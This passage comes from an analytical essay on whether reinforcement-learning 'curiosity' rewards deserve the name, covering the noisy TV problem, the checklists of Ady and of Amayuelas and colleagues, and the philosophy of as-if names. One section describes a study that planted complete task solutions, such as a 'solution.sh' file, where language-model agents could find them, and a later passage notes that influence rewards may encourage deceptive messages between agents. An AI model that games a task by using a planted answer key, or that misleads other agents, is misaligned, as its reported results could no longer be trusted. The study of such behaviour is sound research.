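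| Ceases when satisfied | Only where the world is predictable | Fades with visits, even if the agent has learned nothing | Fades as learning finishes |
| Voluntary exposure | Partly: favours places that have been surprising | Partly: favours places the agent has seldom visited | Partly: favours places where forecasts have been improving |
| Transience | No | No | No |
| Builds on existing knowledge | No | No | Partly: gives little reward for what is still too hard |

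None of the formulas has a term for a question, so none can distinguish an observation that answers a question from one that is merely new. None has a term for attention either. If a robot leaves a puzzling toy to recharge its battery, the toy offers the same reward when the robot returns. Ady and colleagues think the transience of curiosity, its tendency to lapse when attention moves elsewhere, is useful because a learner needs some way to give up on questions it can never answer. A distractible agent might also get away from a noisy TV if something else in the room caught its attention.

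The paper's main criticism is that intrinsic rewards are reactive. The agent can get a reward for a new observation only after making it, when it is no longer new, and the reward then draws the agent back to the same place. A curious reader, by contrast, has no reason to reread a page after finding out what they wanted to know.

This complaint applies less to an agent that plans ahead. In the alarm environment from Viteri and colleagues, an agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine because it expects to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. Once it has learned this, inspecting again would bring no reward. This comes close to directedness and to ceasing when satisfied, although the agent is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty as a whole rather than for answering one particular question.

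### An agent that goes back to the bookshop

Ady and colleagues also built a simple agent with three of the properties: directedness, ceasing when satisfied and voluntary exposure. The agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid modelled on trips to a bookshop. It can stay put or move sideways, up or diagonally up, and when it leaves the top it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The central square is the bookshop. Whenever the agent enters it, the program picks one of nine squares near the top as a target, which stands for the page that answers a question in a new book. The task itself gives no reward.

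While there is a target, the program gives every other square a temporary negative value, which is lower the farther the square is from the target. The agent follows these values straight to the target, and the program then deletes both the target and the values. Voluntary exposure comes from a change to the ordinary learning rule. After each step, the program adjusts the lasting value V of the square x that the agent has just left, in proportion to

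δ = R + γV(x′) − [V(x) + V_c(x)]

Here R is the task reward (always 0), x′ is the next square, and V_c is the temporary value. V_c is negative on the way to a target, so subtracting it raises the lasting value of the squares the agent passes through while "curious". The increase is largest at the bookshop, where the journey starts.

In 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the agent learned to go directly from the bottom row to the bookshop. The bookshop ended with the highest lasting value on the grid, while the values of the target squares stayed near zero. Ady and colleagues then removed one property at a time:

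- Without directedness, the agent wandered and reached an average of 1.2 targets per run. In nearly half the runs, it reached none.
- Without ceasing when satisfied, it went to its first target and stayed there, adding 4,996 further visits.
- Without voluntary exposure, it still went straight to each target but never learned to return to the bookshop. It reached 54.2 targets on average, far fewer than the complete agent.

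The temporary values were made negative because some psychologists, including Loewenstein, describe curiosity as unpleasant. When positive values that rose towards the target were used instead, the agent behaved almost identically. An observer could not tell from its movements whether it was escaping something bad or approaching something good.

The removals are less informative than they look, because the program makes the agent go straight to the target and stop there, and deleting those instructions was bound to remove the behaviour. The preference for the bookshop is more interesting because the agent had to learn it. But this learning didn't always lead to sensible behaviour. On a grid 101 squares wide, with no fixed point to return to, the agent could get stuck in an area that had gained value on the way to an earlier target. In one run it visited the bookshop only twice. An agent built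 to copy human curiosity can therefore also become fixated on a place where there is nothing useful to find.

The agent also learns nothing by reaching a target, because Ady and colleagues gave it a perfect map and told it where each target was. They present the map and the target locations as stand-ins for parts that nobody yet knows how to build, such as a way for a machine to notice a gap in its own knowledge. But without such a gap there is no known unknown, and the agent's behavior resembles going to a given location more than trying to find something out.

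### Five commitments for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions such as running a command or searching the web. It bases each choice on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes its earlier actions and their results. Its weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while it works. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents "explore stochastically", meaning that they try varied things but don't improve a model of their surroundings and use it to decide what to try next.

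Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve "curiosity" for agents that meet four commitments, and they propose a behavioural test for each. A fifth commitment applies only to what they call open-ended curiosity.

| Commitment | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions | The agent forecasts the result of an action before taking it, and researchers score the forecast |
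| Update the predictions from what happens during the task | After a set of observations, errors on new cases fall more than for an agent that didn't see them |
| Choose actions for what they will teach | Between actions of similar use for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when researchers remove the intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Accuracy survives clearing the context window, but not clearing the agent's stored memory as well |
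| Choose what to investigate | None |

Suppose an agent is studying a new material. If it generates many varied ideas and tests them in any order, it is exploring stochastically. A curious agent would keep several rival hypotheses, work out which experiment would best distinguish between them, run it, and use the result to plan the next one.

The tests are useful because researchers can apply them without knowing how the agent works inside. When researchers can't inspect an agent, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend saying only that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity. They judged each system from published descriptions and didn't run the tests. So for agents whose workings are hidden, their general claim that current agents do not explore curiously is stronger than their rule allows.

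### A bonus for unlikely answers

One of their targets is a method that Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, call curiosity-driven exploration. They train a language model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and an added bonus:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question and earlier words)

Here T is the number of words (or parts of words) in the model's answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each word oₜ before writing it. If the model gave the words in a two-word answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the bonus is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 bits. Dai and colleagues compare the model with young children, who respond confidently to what is familiar and explore what is new. Their method, which also includes a second bonus, improved scores by about 3 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

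The formula looks like the surprise reward, −log q(x), but here x is the model's own words instead of an event in the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude, correctly for this formula, that the bonus doesn't meet the commitment to predict the environment. A model could earn the bonus with improbable nonsense, which is one reason Dai and colleagues limit its size relative to the reward for correctness.

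The verdict leaves out the second bonus, for which Dai and colleagues train several estimates of the score an answer will receive and reward the model where the estimates disagree. The score comes from an outside check of the answer, so this bonus does concern how something outside the model responds. But it applies only during training, so by the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues it wouldn't make the finished model curious about a new problem.

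### Memory and research systems

Some agents keep records between attempts. Reflexion stores written reflections on past failures, and Voyager builds a library of small programs for skills it has mastered. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that these records change what the agents do later. But neither system scores predictions about its environment, so neither can choose actions based on whether they are expected to improve those predictions. A memory system could meet the commitments if it stored predictions, scored them, and chose actions expected to improve them.

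Automated research systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve can pick their own sub-goals, but people still set the overall problem, so Amayuelas and colleagues don't count them as open-ended in their sense.

They think three other systems come close to what they want. In one of them, WorldLLM, a language model writes hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them after each round of observations, and is rewarded only for how well the hypotheses predict. They treat WorldLLM as meeting all four basic commitments, yet prediction error was the reward that worked best in it. The learning-progress reward did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

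They write that an agent must act on expected improvement in its predictions, but they allow prediction error as one measure of that improvement. Their list therefore includes the formula that fails at the noisy TV. Prediction error is a reasonable measure in a world without noise, but an agent that uses it would fail their third test in front of static, so whether it counts as curious depends on where researchers test it.

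### Learning within the context window

Amayuelas and colleagues answer several objections. One is that agents with tools already interact with their surroundings. They reply that curiosity requires interaction, but that interaction doesn't by itself improve any prediction. Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. They reply that this usually happens in training, too late to affect what the agent investigates in its current task.

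The most serious objection is that a language model already learns from the text in its context window. If an agent tries a command and gets an error message, its later predictions reflect the error even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have described it as approximate Bayesian updating.

Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can satisfy the commitments to predict and to update. This weakens their objection that the model is a fixed function, since Bayes' rule is fixed too, and an agent that follows it still changes its beliefs. Their case then depends on the other two basic commitments. In-context learning doesn't make an agent choose actions for what it will learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context window. They add that prompting can't fix either problem, but for the choice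 of actions that is an empirical claim. An agent told to run the most informative experiment might pass most of their third test, and they don't report trying this.

Curiosity may not require retaining improvements either. Someone with severe amnesia may ask questions, follow up on the answers and forget the whole conversation an hour later. Most people would probably say this person had been curious.

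*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* tests whether in-context learning can at least supply a curiosity reward. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and their colleagues trained a sequence model to predict the results of random actions, then froze it. A second program learned to choose actions using rewards calculated from the frozen model's predictions. One reward was plain surprise, and another measured how much better the model predicted everything that came later with an observation in its input than without it.

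They tried this in three settings, each with a source of noise that the program could choose or avoid. In Mastermind, a player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. In the noisy version, the environment replaced one colour with random colours before giving feedback, so guesses containing that colour were less informative. The surprise reward did nearly as well as possible without noise but worse than random guessing with it, while the reward for better later predictions remained effective. The results were similar in Alchemy, a game of working out how potions change stones. In a task of estimating an unknown function, the surprise reward again led the program to the noisiest places.

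In all three settings, one action didn't change the conditions for the next. The researchers prove that outside such settings, no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. One reason is that an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the agent anything about its environment. Suppose a lift takes an agent to one of eight floors at random, and the agent already knows the whole building. Seeing the floor number gives it 3 bits of information about the view when it steps out, but teaches it nothing about the building. An agent rewarded for better later predictions would keep returning to the lift.

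The proof rules out an exact match but not a useful approximation. Still, the experiments don't show that ordinary language-model agents explore this way. The researchers trained small models for each setting, and they warn that large general-purpose models often depart from proper Bayesian updating.

### Agents that overlook the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured what language-model agents do with useful information they weren't looking for. The researchers put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. In two sets of tasks, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's folder. In the third, the agent could get it by running a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The table gives the range over three models.

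| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, calendars and similar) | over 90% | at most 6% |

Engländer and colleagues found no case of an agent suspecting a trap. They had GLM-4.7, one of the models they were testing, classify what it and a second model wrote after seeing the solution, in runs where it went unused. GLM-4.7 was partly judging its own work, but the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found the supporting evidence correct. On the software repairs, more than 96% of the runs it judged contained no mention of the solution. The agents could use the information when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, asking one of them to reflect on what it had just seen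 raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%. More reasoning also raised use, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. An extra tool for editing files made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen. Three attempts to train the habit of using such information all failed.

They call the missing ability environmental curiosity, but the test measures something narrower. The file would help with the task, so even an agent that cared only about finishing would have reason to open it. A high score would show alertness without showing curiosity. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model could have learned to leave an answer key alone, as a conscientious student might, without writing about it. Scores improved with more reasoning, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

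The agents in Engländer and colleagues' study had the information in their context windows and didn't follow it up, so the results fit better with the commitment about choosing actions. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the results as evidence that agents with tools don't measurably improve their predictions, but the study didn't measure predictions.

Some studies of chatbots use a much looser standard. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) counts a reply as curious if it contains at least one question that seeks information. If someone mentions the rituals around football matches in Brazil, asking about popular traditions counts, but saying "intrigued" and listing some traditions doesn't. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) separates questions that express curiosity from other kinds, and specifies that it studies curiosity in conversation, not as a psychological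 state. A chatbot that ended every reply with a polite question could score well on the first paper's measure even if the answers never affected what it did next.

### Passing one list and failing the other

The agent from Ady and colleagues has three of their five properties, but it would not meet the commitment to update predictions because it starts with a perfect map. Conversely, a program that studied one subject continuously and kept everything it learned could meet the four basic commitments, which don't require it to drop a question when something distracts it or to look for new things to wonder about.

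The lists also differ when applied to people. A reader who wonders how the fluid got on the wall is a model case of curiosity for Ady and colleagues. The same reader fits poorly with Amayuelas and colleagues' view that curiosity concerns how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, because the fluid was on the wall before the reader opened the book. It stretches their view to count the reader as predicting what the next page will reveal. A historian who wonders why an empire fell fits it even less well.

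These differences partly reflect different purposes. Ady and colleagues start with people because they want machines to gain the benefits of human curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues want engineers to state exactly what a "curious" system does, so they start with what earlier systems had in common. Engineers can use their list to check whether a new system lacks something the older ones had, but not whether the older ones deserved to be called curious.

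Neither list specifies how many items are enough. Ady and colleagues say that three of their five properties already produce behaviour like a keen reader's, and Amayuelas and colleagues write at one point of meeting the commitments "to some degree". Even meeting every item on both lists would not show that a system wants to know anything. Ady and colleagues treat curiosity in people as partly an emotional condition, but their five properties describe what a learner seeks, does and retains. Amayuelas and colleagues say that their category is computational.

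## What a failure shows about an as-if name

A checklist compares a formula with curiosity on many points at once. Critics of the name often rely on just one difference, the noisy TV. Their argument goes like this:

1. Curiosity does not keep a person in front of endless noise.
2. A prediction-error reward keeps an agent there.
3. If two motives produce different behaviour in the same situation, they are not the same motive.
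4. Therefore, a prediction-error reward is not curiosity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the name must either reject a premise or explain that the name never meant the two were the same.

### Checking the premises

The first premise may be a claim about people or about the word "curiosity". As a claim about people it is doubtful, because participants in the maze experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues kept returning to a region of random pictures. Someone could protect the premise by defining "curious" to exclude a person who stays with the noise, and calling that person merely hooked. The premise would then be true whatever people do, so it would no longer be a finding. A defender of the agent could likewise say that it was curious in the maze and merely hooked at the TV.

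The second premise is true of prediction error, both mathematically and in most experiments where agents could seek out the noise, but not of learning progress or information gain when the agent calculates them correctly, because static eventually stops producing either. Even if the rest of the argument works, it counts only against the prediction-error formula, not every attempt to write curiosity as a reward.

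The third premise usually goes unstated, and it leaves out an agent's other motives, which also affect its behaviour. Suppose two robots get the same prediction-error reward of 0.25 per step for watching static. One also has a battery, and gets 1 per step for charging it when it runs low. The robot with the battery leaves the screen from time to time and the other never does, although their curiosity terms are identical. People who walk away from a screen may also be hungry or late for something, so their leaving doesn't show that they have lost interest. Whether they come back is better evidence. The robot comes back because it gets the same reward for watching static after charging as before. If people with nothing better to do stay away, their interest must have faded, and the third premise holds for that comparison.

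### The literal reading

Taken literally, the name "curiosity" implies that the agent wants to find things out. A fixation is poor evidence against that, because a gambler who can't leave a slot machine still wants something. To settle whether the agent wants anything, we would need an account of what it takes to have a desire.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses several such accounts, including functionalist ones, which identify a desire by the role it plays in a larger system. One version, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, bases its description of that role on common-sense truisms about the mind. Another, psychofunctionalism, bases it on an empirical theory of human cognition. The two versions can treat the noisy TV differently. "Curious people lose interest in what they can't learn" sounds like a truism, so by Lewis's method the agent's fixation counts against calling the agent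 curious. But if the best theory of human curiosity included an attraction to rarely seen pictures, even random ones, losing interest in noise would not be part of curiosity's role, and the fixation would not count against the agent under psychofunctionalism.

Neither version makes the literal reading likely for the Doom agent. Common sense and psychology both connect curiosity with noticing a gap in one's knowledge and recognising what would fill it, while the agent's reward is a single number that depends on a forecast. This objection is stronger than the one from the noisy TV and doesn't depend on that experiment. It doesn't apply to machines in general, since on one of the accounts in *AI Wellbeing*, agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

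*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring a mind, human-like or otherwise, from performance without adequate evidence. The same caution should apply to failures, since getting stuck at a screen is only weak evidence that an agent has no mind.

### Drives that misfire

Defenders of a functional reading can accept that the agent fails at the TV but deny that this matters, because human drives misfire too. A taste for sugar leads people to eat ripe fruit, but also too many sweets, and we still call it an appetite.

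In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) make a similar point about optical illusions. A line that runs away from the viewer casts a shorter image on the eye than a horizontal line of the same length, so the brain lengthens it to compensate. This correction is right in a three-dimensional world but causes an error when the lines are drawn on a flat page. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that intelligent systems depend on processes that make "useful errors".

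The comparison suits prediction error quite well. Where there is no irreducible noise, a prediction error means the agent has something left to learn, so seeking out errors makes sense. At the TV, the errors come from noise that the agent can't learn to predict, so the rule that helped it elsewhere misleads it.

But an illusion needs unusual conditions, such as a drawing that appears to have depth, and noise isn't unusual. Leaves, water and crowds are all partly unpredictable, and a robot rewarded for prediction error would meet them on any street. The reply works well for the Atari games in which Burda and colleagues saw no noisy TV effect. Anyone who used it for a robot outdoors might have to excuse failures constantly.

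The reply also holds only if people and agents make mistakes for similar reasons. In the maze experiment, novelty fitted people's clicks better than surprise did, so a shared mistake is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Wishful mnemonics

Other critics object to psychological names whether or not the agent fails. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott wrote that this researcher is "merely begging the question", and should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

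For example, the Doom agent's reward, G0034, is proportional to the squared error in a forecast of 288 numbers. Nobody would conclude from this description that the agent will walk away from unpredictable pictures, and a reader who did the algebra would suspect the opposite. People expect it to leave because the reward is called "curiosity".

Mitchell finds wishful mnemonics throughout modern AI, including "machine learning" and the names of tests. After programs beat human scores on tests named after reading comprehension and language understanding, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of those skills. Language systems have improved enormously since 2021, but her point about the names doesn't depend on how good the systems are.

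She also considers the defence that such words are only shorthand among experts. She answers that the public and journalists may take the shorthand at face value, and that it can unconsciously shape how experts think. Her examples are quotations, such as a researcher describing what AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "thought" about its chances of winning. These show that experts talk this way, but not that doing so misled them.

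Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list "curiosity" and "fear" among techniques that have suggestive definitions, meaning technical terms whose everyday sense brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. They don't want to ban such terms, and accept that a properly qualified comparison can be a fruitful source of inspiration. Elsewhere, they praise the inventors of dropout, a method for training neural networks, who speculated at length about its similarity to sexual reproduction but kept this in a section headed "Motivation".

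Lipton and Steinhardt think a suggestive word does lasting harm once it has a technical meaning, because every later paper will confuse readers whether it adopts the word or replaces it. Researchers studying intrinsic rewards have tried both. Bhaskara and Wang number their versions of "curiosity", while Hou and colleagues describe their method as "learning progress". Lipton and Steinhardt object less to words with several meanings when the words express an aspiration, as "artificial intelligence" does in the name of a university department. By that standard, it is reasonable to call a research topic "curiosity" but risky to use the word for a term in an equation.

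The recent critique *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* describes a history in AI of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds, and says that psychology has weak theoretical foundations. Together, these weaknesses could lead people to accept a reward formula as a theory of human curiosity mainly because it was already called "curiosity".

### The intentional stance

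Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), the best-known philosophical defence of describing machines in mental terms, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we trace what happens in its circuits. From the design stance, we follow its program and assume that it works properly. From the intentional stance, we suppose that the computer has certain information and goals, and work out its most rational move. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because his definition of an intentional system requires only that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing them.

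An observer who takes the intentional stance towards the Doom agent might suppose that it wants to learn about the maze. The observer would then correctly predict that it will enter the next room, but would also expect it to leave a noisy TV, which it doesn't. Dennett writes that when a person surprises us, we revise our view of what they know or want before we doubt their rationality. For the agent, the obvious revision is that it wants observations it can't predict. Watching static is rational given that desire, so the observer can predict the agent's behavior again. Dennett's approach therefore still allows us to say that the agent wants something, but the noisy TV shows that we were wrong to guess that it wants knowledge.

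Dennett recommends the intentional stance when the physical and design stances are impractical, as they were for the best chess computers of his day. A reward formula is often simple enough to use directly. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a post on an online forum, calls the stance the best available tool for explaining what language models do. The case for it is stronger with language models because nobody has a short formula that predicts their replies.

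Bennett adds a "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. His example is an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiological description is unlikely to reveal what all this behaviour has in common, whereas "it wants food" does. Agents rewarded for prediction error also do varied things, such as entering rooms, firing guns and changing channels. But the same reward encouraged all of these, so the mechanism already shows what they have in common, and calling the agents "curious" adds no further unity.

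### Taking scientists at their word

Biologists report that neurons prefer things and that fruit flies and plants decide. Figdor (2017), in *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates*, argues that we should interpret such reports literally by default. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a blog post about her book, she explains that this is a view about what the words refer to. "Decide" refers to the same capacity in a fly as in a person, so "flies decide" is a claim that could turn out to be false. She applies the view only to living things, but says this limit is empirical and may not survive advances in AI.

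Much of Figdor's argument comes from mathematical models. Smortchkova explains in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, that Figdor thinks scientists are justified in extending a psychological word to a new domain when a model that works for people also works there. One of her examples is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists extended it from humans and animals to single neurons, along with its vocabulary of expectation and surprise.

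Figdor's reasoning starts from a model that already works for people, so it gives less support than it seems to for calling a reward formula "curiosity". Schmidhuber wrote the prediction-error reward for machines, and the maze experiment didn't favour it as a model of people. By Figdor's standard, "this agent is curious" is a claim that can be false, and the human evidence gives it little support.

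Figdor's view also makes it harder to defend a psychological name as a technical term. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she criticises the idea that psychological words have a separate, weaker meaning when scientists apply them to non-humans, because she finds no independent reason to separate the meanings that way. An engineer could answer that she is discussing words in scientific findings, and that a definition at the start of a paper isn't a finding. That answer is fair as long as the engineer keeps to the definition, but it fails once the engineer explains the agent's behaviour by its curiosity.

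Smortchkova points out that the models which fit people are already very abstract, so a psychological word may have lost its ordinary meaning before anyone extends it to flies or neurons. Another review of *Pieces of Mind*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, objects that Figdor overlooks cases where two capacities are similar but neither is a lesser version of the other. Seeking prediction errors could be related to curiosity in this way, as a distinct tendency that overlaps with it in environments with little random noise. Calling that tendency either full or diluted curiosity would then be a mistake.

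### Applying rich terms with care

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, accept some psychological words for machines and are wary of others. "Memory" has separate histories in computing and psychology, so readers seldom confuse its two senses. They think "learning" is broad enough to apply to machines, though Mitchell disagrees. They ask for more care with what they call rich psychological concepts, such as agency, perception and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others). Researchers already dispute which animals have these. Curiosity fits this description, though it isn't among their examples.

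Shevlin and Halina also take their model of good practice from research on theory of mind. A chimpanzee that seems to know what another believes may only be following a rule, such as expecting others to choose the container where they saw food placed. Psychologists therefore designed experiments to separate the two explanations, just as the noisy TV is meant to separate curiosity from error-seeking. In 2018, a neural network called ToMnet passed a traditional false-belief test after training only on the behaviour of other agents. Psychologists would say that it reads behaviour rather than minds. Shevlin and Halina value this result because it shows that an agent can pass the test without attributing beliefs to anyone.

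The noisy TV problem shows that agents with a prediction-error reward seek errors rather than knowledge, yet these agents also enter new rooms. Entering new rooms is therefore poor evidence of a desire to know, in a rat as much as in a machine.

Shevlin and Halina also warn that some, perhaps all, rich terms are "thick concepts", which both describe and evaluate. They worry that readers of the phrase "intrinsically motivated [artificial] agents" will assume that the systems literally have desires, or even moral responsibility. They suggest, among other things, inventing new psychological terms for machines. Figdor opposes separate vocabularies because they hide what different creatures have in common. The choice is easier for these rewards because plain descriptions already exist, such as "error-seeking", which would not lead anyone to expect the agent to leave the static.

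### As-if claims in economics

Economists have argued for decades about whether a model can be good when it describes people as doing something they don't do. Milton Friedman defended such models in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay, calls it the most influential and controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman wrote that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls, and that the leaves on a tree lie as if each had tried to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts where they will be densest, and Friedman thought it should be judged by its predictions. He used the same argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit.

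Friedman's discussion of falling objects is the most useful for the noisy TV. In a vacuum, an object falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. The formula is nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but far off for a feather. The feather doesn't refute the claim that such balls fall as if in a vacuum. But Friedman insisted that the hypothesis must include a statement of where the formula works. Someone who compares the agent at the TV with the feather must therefore also say which situations correspond to the ball.

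Berg and Gigerenzer argue that behavioural economists have relied on Friedman's defence while promising more realistic psychology. In their view, many of these economists kept the old formulas and added parameters with psychological names. One of their main examples is Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion. If it described how people think, they would go through every option, work out the effects of being ahead or behind, add these to their own payoff and choose the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer doubt that anyone could defend this as realistic. They also find the explanation nearly circular, because economists see people share, infer that they have social preferences, and then explain the sharing by those preferences.

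A formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit old data without predicting new data. Berg and Gigerenzer's example is cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. When its five parameters were fitted to one set of gambles, it matched 99% of majority choices. With parameters from an earlier study, it predicted only 75%, while a simple rule with no adjustable parameters predicted 85%. Gigerenzer helped develop that rule, so he isn't a neutral judge.

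The economists Binmore and Shaked want researchers to state where a theory applies and then test it on data they didn't use to build it. They accuse Fehr and Schmidt of using inconsistent parameters for different data sets. Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2010). Researchers can also test whether people think in the way the formula describes. *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game* derives predictions about response times from the assumption that they do.

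The objection about realistic thinking applies differently to artificial agents. People may only behave as if they used Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but the program that trained the agents of Hughes and colleagues actually calculated the weighted differences, and the Doom agent's training program calculated prediction errors. The process that produces these rewards is known, but whether to call it curiosity or a concern about inequity is open to doubt.

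### When a failure refutes an as-if name

An as-if claim is almost uninformative without a stated range of situations. Even a stone behaves as if it were curious in situations where a curious person would sit still. If someone claims only that an agent behaves as if it were curious in some situations, no failure can count against the claim, and a success hardly supports it.

A stated range makes the claim testable. Someone might say that in any maze without irreducible noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error explores as a curious person would. The TV's static is irreducible noise, so the agent's failure there is outside the range and doesn't refute the claim. A failure inside the range would refute it, and Savinov and colleagues may have found one in an agent they suspected of staying near textured walls. If they were right, noise wasn't the cause, and the claim needs a narrower range,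 such as noise-free mazes that the agent's network can learn.

Researchers could rescue any claim by narrowing its range after each failure. Friedman expected them to revise the range as evidence accumulated, so a revision is legitimate in itself, but it should help to predict cases that nobody had in mind when making it. The restriction to worlds without noise meets this standard, because it goes back to Schmidhuber's 1991 warning but also covers the agent that got stuck between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, where the noise came from the game's controls. A restriction that excluded only screens of static would have missed that case.

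Authors who write "curious agent" seldom state the range of situations the name covers, so their as-if claim is too weak for the noisy TV to refute. The failure is still important news for readers, who will assume a range based on their own experience of curious people.

### Three faults in a name

The argument from the noisy TV does not distinguish between three ways a name can be bad. The formula may produce different behaviour from the trait, the behaviour may match but have a different cause, or the name may express approval that the formula does not justify. A comparison with people or animals can reveal the first fault. Finding the second requires evidence about mechanisms, and finding the third requires comparing the quality the word is used to praise with what the formula measures.

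| Name | Different behaviour | Different cause | Unearned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, for prediction error | Plausible for plain static, but untested | Best-supported fault | Minor |
| Empowerment | In some cases | Unclear | Main fault |
| Influence | No clear case | Unclear | Only when "social" suggests "sociable" |
| Inequity aversion | Clear for fairness, doubtful for people | Clear when the name is "guilt" | Main fault |

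Critics usually say that curiosity rewards produce the wrong behaviour. The human evidence gives stronger support to the objection that the behaviour has a different cause in people, since novelty seems to have drawn them back to the noise. A correct learning-progress reward would fade at the random pictures, but some people kept going back to them. Fixing the noisy-TV problem may therefore make an agent more useful but less like those people. The approval implied by "curiosity" does less harm, partly because researchers so readily call an agent a "couch potato" when it gets stuck.

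Saying that a robot empowers someone is normally praise, but empowerment is measured as channel capacity, which also counts worthless outcomes, such as the settings of a board of useless switches. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a similar problem in research on fairness, where "opportunity" and "discrimination" became names for simple statistics about a model's predictions. They think this has misinformed policymakers about how easily engineers can build ethical aims into software. An official who reads that a robot "maximises human empowerment" could make the same mistake. The name can also lead readers to expect the wrong behaviour, as with the hovering copilot in Lunar Lander. It is also hard to tell whether people themselves are motivated by empowerment, since the alchemy game couldn't separate a desire for options from a desire for new elements.

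"Influence" is the most accurate of the four names, provided that nobody reads "social influence" as a promise of help.

The problem with "inequity aversion" is partly the word "inequity", which means an unjust difference, while the formula measures any difference. Destroying a richer neighbour's apples reduces inequality without making anything fairer, though the formula may still predict how some people behave. Calling the penalty "guilt" also misstates its cause, because the penalty doesn't depend on having done anything wrong.

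### Where the comparison with social rewards is weak

The failure of curiosity rewards in front of a noisy TV does not establish that social reward terms, such as one named after fairness, will go wrong among people. They may, but the two cases differ too much to infer one from the other.

Researchers who build curious agents generally agree that watching static for ever is a failure. There is less agreement about whether destroying the apples is one, because it may be the kind of punishment that Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain. The answer depends on whether the name is meant to describe a model of people or a standard of fairness.

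The two rewards also need different repairs. An engineer can repair a prediction-error reward by estimating the noise and subtracting it. The inequity-aversion reward lacks information, because running totals of apples don't show who robbed whom. A designer has to add that information, and must first decide which kinds of history matter to fairness.

Unlike static, other agents also react to the agent. The influence reward, for example, may encourage useful or deceptive messages, depending on whether listeners can learn to ignore a speaker who misleads them. A single outcome, good or bad, therefore shows less about a social reward than the TV shows about prediction error, because it depends partly on how the other agents responded.

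The names also describe different parties. "Curious" describes the agent that receives the reward. When an assistant maximises someone else's empowerment, "empowered" describes that person, and the assistant doesn't need any psychological trait. An as-if reading can be enough for a robot that only has to cross a maze, but not for the person being assisted, because calling them empowered implies that they can actually do more of what matters to them. Researchers can check this by watching what the person achieves and asking how much control they feel they have.
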